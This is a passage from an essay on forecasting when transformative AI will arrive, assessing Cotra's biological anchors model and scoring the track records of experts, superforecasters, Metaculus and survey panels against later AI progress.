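Without limits on algorithmic progress, varying the halving time across its range moves the date by 11 years. With limits, progress faster than Cotra assumed makes almost no difference, because the algorithms reach their thousandfold limit early and then stop improving. The limit is therefore as important as the rate, and it is harder to estimate because no trend shows where progress will end.

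The full model combines all six anchors and lets the trends flatten gradually. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, it put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and thought plausible inputs could put it anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

Cotra's median is about a decade earlier than the 2061 estimate from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. The two estimates may not be independent, which would weaken the support each gives the other. Muehlhauser had already warned that earlier hardware projections were widely known and had probably influenced what experts said.

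### Yudkowsky's criticism and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he did not trust the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He thought either deep learning would pay off quickly or people would find something better well before the 2050s, so Cotra's date was too late either way. This is the hard-work-or-insight problem again, but Yudkowsky used it to argue for earlier dates, while people usually cite missing insights as a reason to expect AI later.

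Yudkowsky's doubt about the anchors is serious because engineers rarely build things the way nature does. Cotra relied partly on a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It found that the human versions typically used energy 10 to 1,000 times less efficiently. If that gap is similar across technologies, the brain is a usable guide to AI. A defender of the method, replying to Yudkowsky (2025) in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, conceded that the support for this step is "very small and fragile".

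In his Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. The anchors that require the most computation best illustrate how it bounds timelines. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that the amount of computation done over all of animal evolution, or less, would be enough. If that much computation becomes affordable this century, anyone who thinks AI is centuries away has to explain why even that would fail. The bound depends on chips getting cheaper for decades, which the blogger Nostalgebraist considered the most influential assumption in the model.

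But a bound on how late AI might come gives little reason to rule out early dates. In late 2021, Karnofsky's own estimate was at least a 10% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2060. By December 2025, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, he put the chance above 50% by about 2031.

### How the inputs held up

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought training on short horizons more likely to be enough, and found progress surprisingly fast. She also raised her estimate of how much computing power a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, because of better chips, bulk discounts and more efficient use. In the worked example, this higher estimate brings the date forward by only about two years, so most of the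 ten-year shift seems to have come from changes in her judgement.

Using other forecasters' inputs moved the date much further. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and some of its questions matched inputs to the model. Hadshar compared the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's inputs in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

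| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Requirements halve every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The spending figure of 2.5 years is an average over a longer period than the 2 years in the worked example. The questions also did not match exactly. The superforecasters predicted retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Spending growth made the most difference, and the superforecasters' predictions of it did badly at the start. By 2023, the largest training run had already cost more than they predicted for 2024. They were also far from accepting the model. With their inputs, it gives about a 35%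 chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when Hadshar's co-authors at the Forecasting Research Institute asked them directly.

Later data show that Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. In 2025 John Crox checked a successor to her model, built by Tom Davidson in 2023, against figures from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Drawing on that check, Alexander reports that both models were close on spending and on the price of computation. But algorithms had become about 3 times more efficient each year, and Cotra had expected about 1.3 times. Smaller errors in the same direction added to the gap, and effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

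Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to between 2 and 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad, undefined goal. A threefold gain each year means that the computation needed halves every 7.6 months, so 16 months was already too long and her adjustment increased the error.

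Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030 as the date for human-level AI. The worked example gives a similar date, with growth of 10.7-fold a year closing the gap by 2033, but only if the limits on algorithms and spending are also removed. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. The second table in this section suggests that this correction would have had to raise the limit on algorithmic progress as well as its rate.

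Armstrong and Sotala's warning was partly right, because the model's largest error was in algorithms, the part that depends most on new ideas. But the ideas came as a series of improvements that researchers could measure as a trend, and they came faster than Cotra expected. The new approach Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared when Alexander wrote in 2026, though Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.

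Cotra has since put a 25% chance on reaching a weaker milestone than transformative AI by 2028, and a 50% chance on reaching it by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gave about 5% and 10% for the same years.

### How much judgement the model removes

The model uses measurements instead of judgement where long records exist, mainly for chip prices and, less firmly, for spending. The rest still depends on judgement, as Cotra openly acknowledges. She describes the thousandfold increase in the lifetime anchor as somewhat arbitrary, and says the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. These intuitions can change the result greatly. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet around that time to what he thought correct and getting a median of about 2030, while the superforecasters' inputs gave 2090. Yudkowsky asked why people who can get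 such different dates from one model don't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

Some large disagreements matter less than they appear to. A horizon of 4.4 years requires about 150,000 times as much computation as one of 15 minutes, but at 1.4 doublings a year the difference is only 12 years. Disagreements about growth rates matter more, because their effect grows every year.

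Cotra's reported uncertainty was also too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used single values for price trends and algorithmic progress, although nobody knew either precisely. The estimate of a 50% chance by 2052 therefore left out much of the uncertainty about both.

The model does offer a way to find mistakes. Crox could trace the error to one input within five years, whereas nobody can break down a survey respondent's "2061" in the same way. Several inputs also meet the conditions under which experts tend to do well, since researchers can measure chip prices and algorithmic efficiency every year and correct their estimates. A reader may still have to defer to experts, but only on narrower questions that can be answered.

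The people who build AI are not always the best placed to answer those questions. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky compared relying only on AI researchers for these forecasts to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He added that no established field of experts studies the question.

There is no such yearly check on the amount of computation required, which Cotra had to estimate from analogies with biology. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a newer model that sets the requirement from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. That model still relies on a judgement about what length of task would let a company do without its human programmers.

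## How experts, superforecasters, Metaculus and the public scored

People who doubt that AI researchers can predict when human-level AI will arrive may prefer to ask people with a good forecasting record. Testing whether they do better requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, which the 2012 comparison of experts with laypeople did not do. Several groups have since made forecasts that can be scored, though most looked only a few years ahead and concerned events much narrower than human-level AI.

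### The case for replacing experts

In 2011 Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting contest run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. They grouped the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that they won easily, even against intelligence analysts, and concludes that a forecaster's mindset matters more than expertise. On this view, governments should replace their usual experts with leading forecasters if forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another.

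There is little evidence for such an exchange. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), technicalities, Yagudin and Arb reviewed every study they could find. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but few studies had compared them with experts. The best of those found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one unpublished study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

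The review also corrected a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The winning forecasts came from a formula that combined the answers of many volunteers, most of them not superforecasters, and gave more weight to people with good records. The analysts had traded on a prediction market, where prices serve as probabilities. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, so much of the advantage came from how the organisers combined the answers. technicalities and colleagues thought that expertise might well help in forecasting machine learning, though they gave this only a 40% probability.

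### The 2022 tournament

The XPT, the tournament that supplied the superforecasters' inputs for Cotra's model, put the same questions to experts and superforecasters. Over four months in 2022, 169 participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive explanations. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts when it announced the accuracy results. The experts came from several fields, and only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI.

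By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

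So on these questions experts clearly forecast better than laypeople, which the 2012 paper had seemed to rule out. The reason is less clear. The participants had spent months on the task and argued over their answers with teammates, so part of the gap may reflect effort rather than knowledge.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited these rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend. The improvement supports Grace's argument for averaging many noisy guesses.

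The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but both groups expected it to be much slower than it was. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
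| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Their Brier score on the question would still be 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who deferred to either group in 2022 would have been unprepared for the result.

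Experts may have scored better on AI because they expected faster progress, rather than because they understood AI better. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but the experts' overestimate was larger. If people who are hopeful about a technology are more likely to work on it, experts will score better in fields that advance quickly than in fields that stall.

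These scores are weak evidence about who is right on timelines. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and they covered at most three years. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, and nobody can score those yet. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the more accurate participants held different views on long-term risks, including risks from AI, and found correlations close to zero. An earlier test will come in 2030, because participants also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 1% and the AI experts gave 9%.

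As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. There were nine experts, so one person changing their mind could account for much of that growth, but it fits Sotala's point that experts in this field disagree even when they know each other's arguments.

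### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public website that combines many people's forecasts on each question into one. Its users range from hobbyists to specialists, and it publishes its record. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from it, with prize money, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts showed no overall lean towards fast or slow progress.

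The benchmark error matters most here, because benchmarks measure what AI can do. Some computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines.

Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in the tournament. On its scale, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over all possible answers scores zero. Metaculus averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than zero. Two-year forecasts were no less accurate than forecasts of less than a year. In an earlier set of AI questions, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77. That average comes from only 11 questions, which differed from the tournament's, so it is at most a hint that forecasting skill and AI safety expertise work well together.

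Metaculus's date for general AI has been no steadier than the researchers' dates. Its median moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Forecasts should change with new information, so the movement alone doesn't prove a mistake, but anyone who planned around the 2021 figure lost 16 years of expected preparation time within two years. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that Metaculus dates had come down to about five years after 2025. The most recent figure is February 2033, as of 4 September 2026, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. If that is right, the date is back where it was in 2023, after three years in which AI improved greatly.

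### The 2025 forecasting survey

A newer test drew on people who expected fast progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and X followers. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
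|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

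OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, and two of the starting scores rose sharply. SWE-bench Verified went to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%, so the forecast gains on those two benchmarks were smaller than they appear in the table.

The benchmark forecasts were still good, and much better than those in the XPT. The forecasters were predicting only one year ahead and could see recent trends. They did worse on what AI would do outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice their forecast. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many of the forecasters who gave reasons assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological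 and similar weapons from "medium" to "high", which the forecasters had given a 30% chance.

They overestimated one thing badly. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but after one year of results the two groups' forecasts had scored about the same. Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors had pointed to 2050, came third out of 421. Someone can also expect benchmark scores to climb quickly but HLMI to take decades, because they think benchmarks leave out most of what human workers do. Scoring more benchmark forecasts won't settle that disagreement.

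### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest attempt so far to build a track record for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute surveys them every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

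The first results repeat the XPT's pattern. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so the model had solved five, while the leading models before it had each solved one. The test is noisy, because one more solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points, but the result still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

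In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this length by how long the tasks take human experts. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The table gives each group's median forecasts. The AGI dates and task forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

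| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI completes eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |

AGI here means a system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a strong professional, at no more than five times the cost. Its arrival date is the year when most of the panel would agree that it exists. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100.

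In the XPT, superforecasters had put advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but they now put AGI three years earlier than experts do. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ. The institute also asked how much AI will change society by 2040, and repeated the question after nine months. On its ten-level scale, the superforecasters who answered both times raised their average by 0.39, the experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Tetlock considered readiness to change one's mind a mark of good forecasters. It helped the superforecasters catch up, though their forecasts in 2022 were still too slow.

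LEAP also shows how a survey's answers can be misreported. The panel predicted what share of its own members would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

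### Predicting when AI would match the forecasters

ForecastBench, another Forecasting Research Institute project, compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In February 2026 the institute published the dates in the table above, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, built by the company Cassi AI, ranked ahead of the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

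Winning requires more than parity, so the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 may still be right, but 2030 and 2033 look too late. A straight-line extrapolation did better than any group's median forecast. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, the institute extended the existing trend in October 2025, before it published the panel's forecasts, and projected parity for November 2026.

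Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, had argued in advance that such a result would mean little. The superforecasters answered different questions from the ones AI systems now answer, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Quick access to data helps on many questions, and with new systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually win by luck. Several superforecasters who gave early dates had made the same points, so they were partly predicting how the test would behave. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

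Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in the summer 2026 tournament by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places in Wilson's individual ranking. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, writing that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. On either account, the gap nearly closed within about a year, and the median expert had expected that to take until 2030.

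### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem that needs an insight nobody can schedule. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In August and September 2025, 277 experts surveyed for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median estimate for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less.

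On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

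Since AI succeeded, the experts who said 81% or more earn a Brier score of 0.04 or better on this question, and those who said 30% or less earn 0.49 or worse. One event can't show which of them forecast well, since things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But a reader deferring to one expert in 2025 could have picked from either group, and both groups were on the panel for their knowledge of AI or its effects. The median forecast did favor success. These forecasts do not test whether anyone can predict when an insight will come, because the experts judged only whether AI would succeed by 2040, and the proof came about 14 months after they answered.
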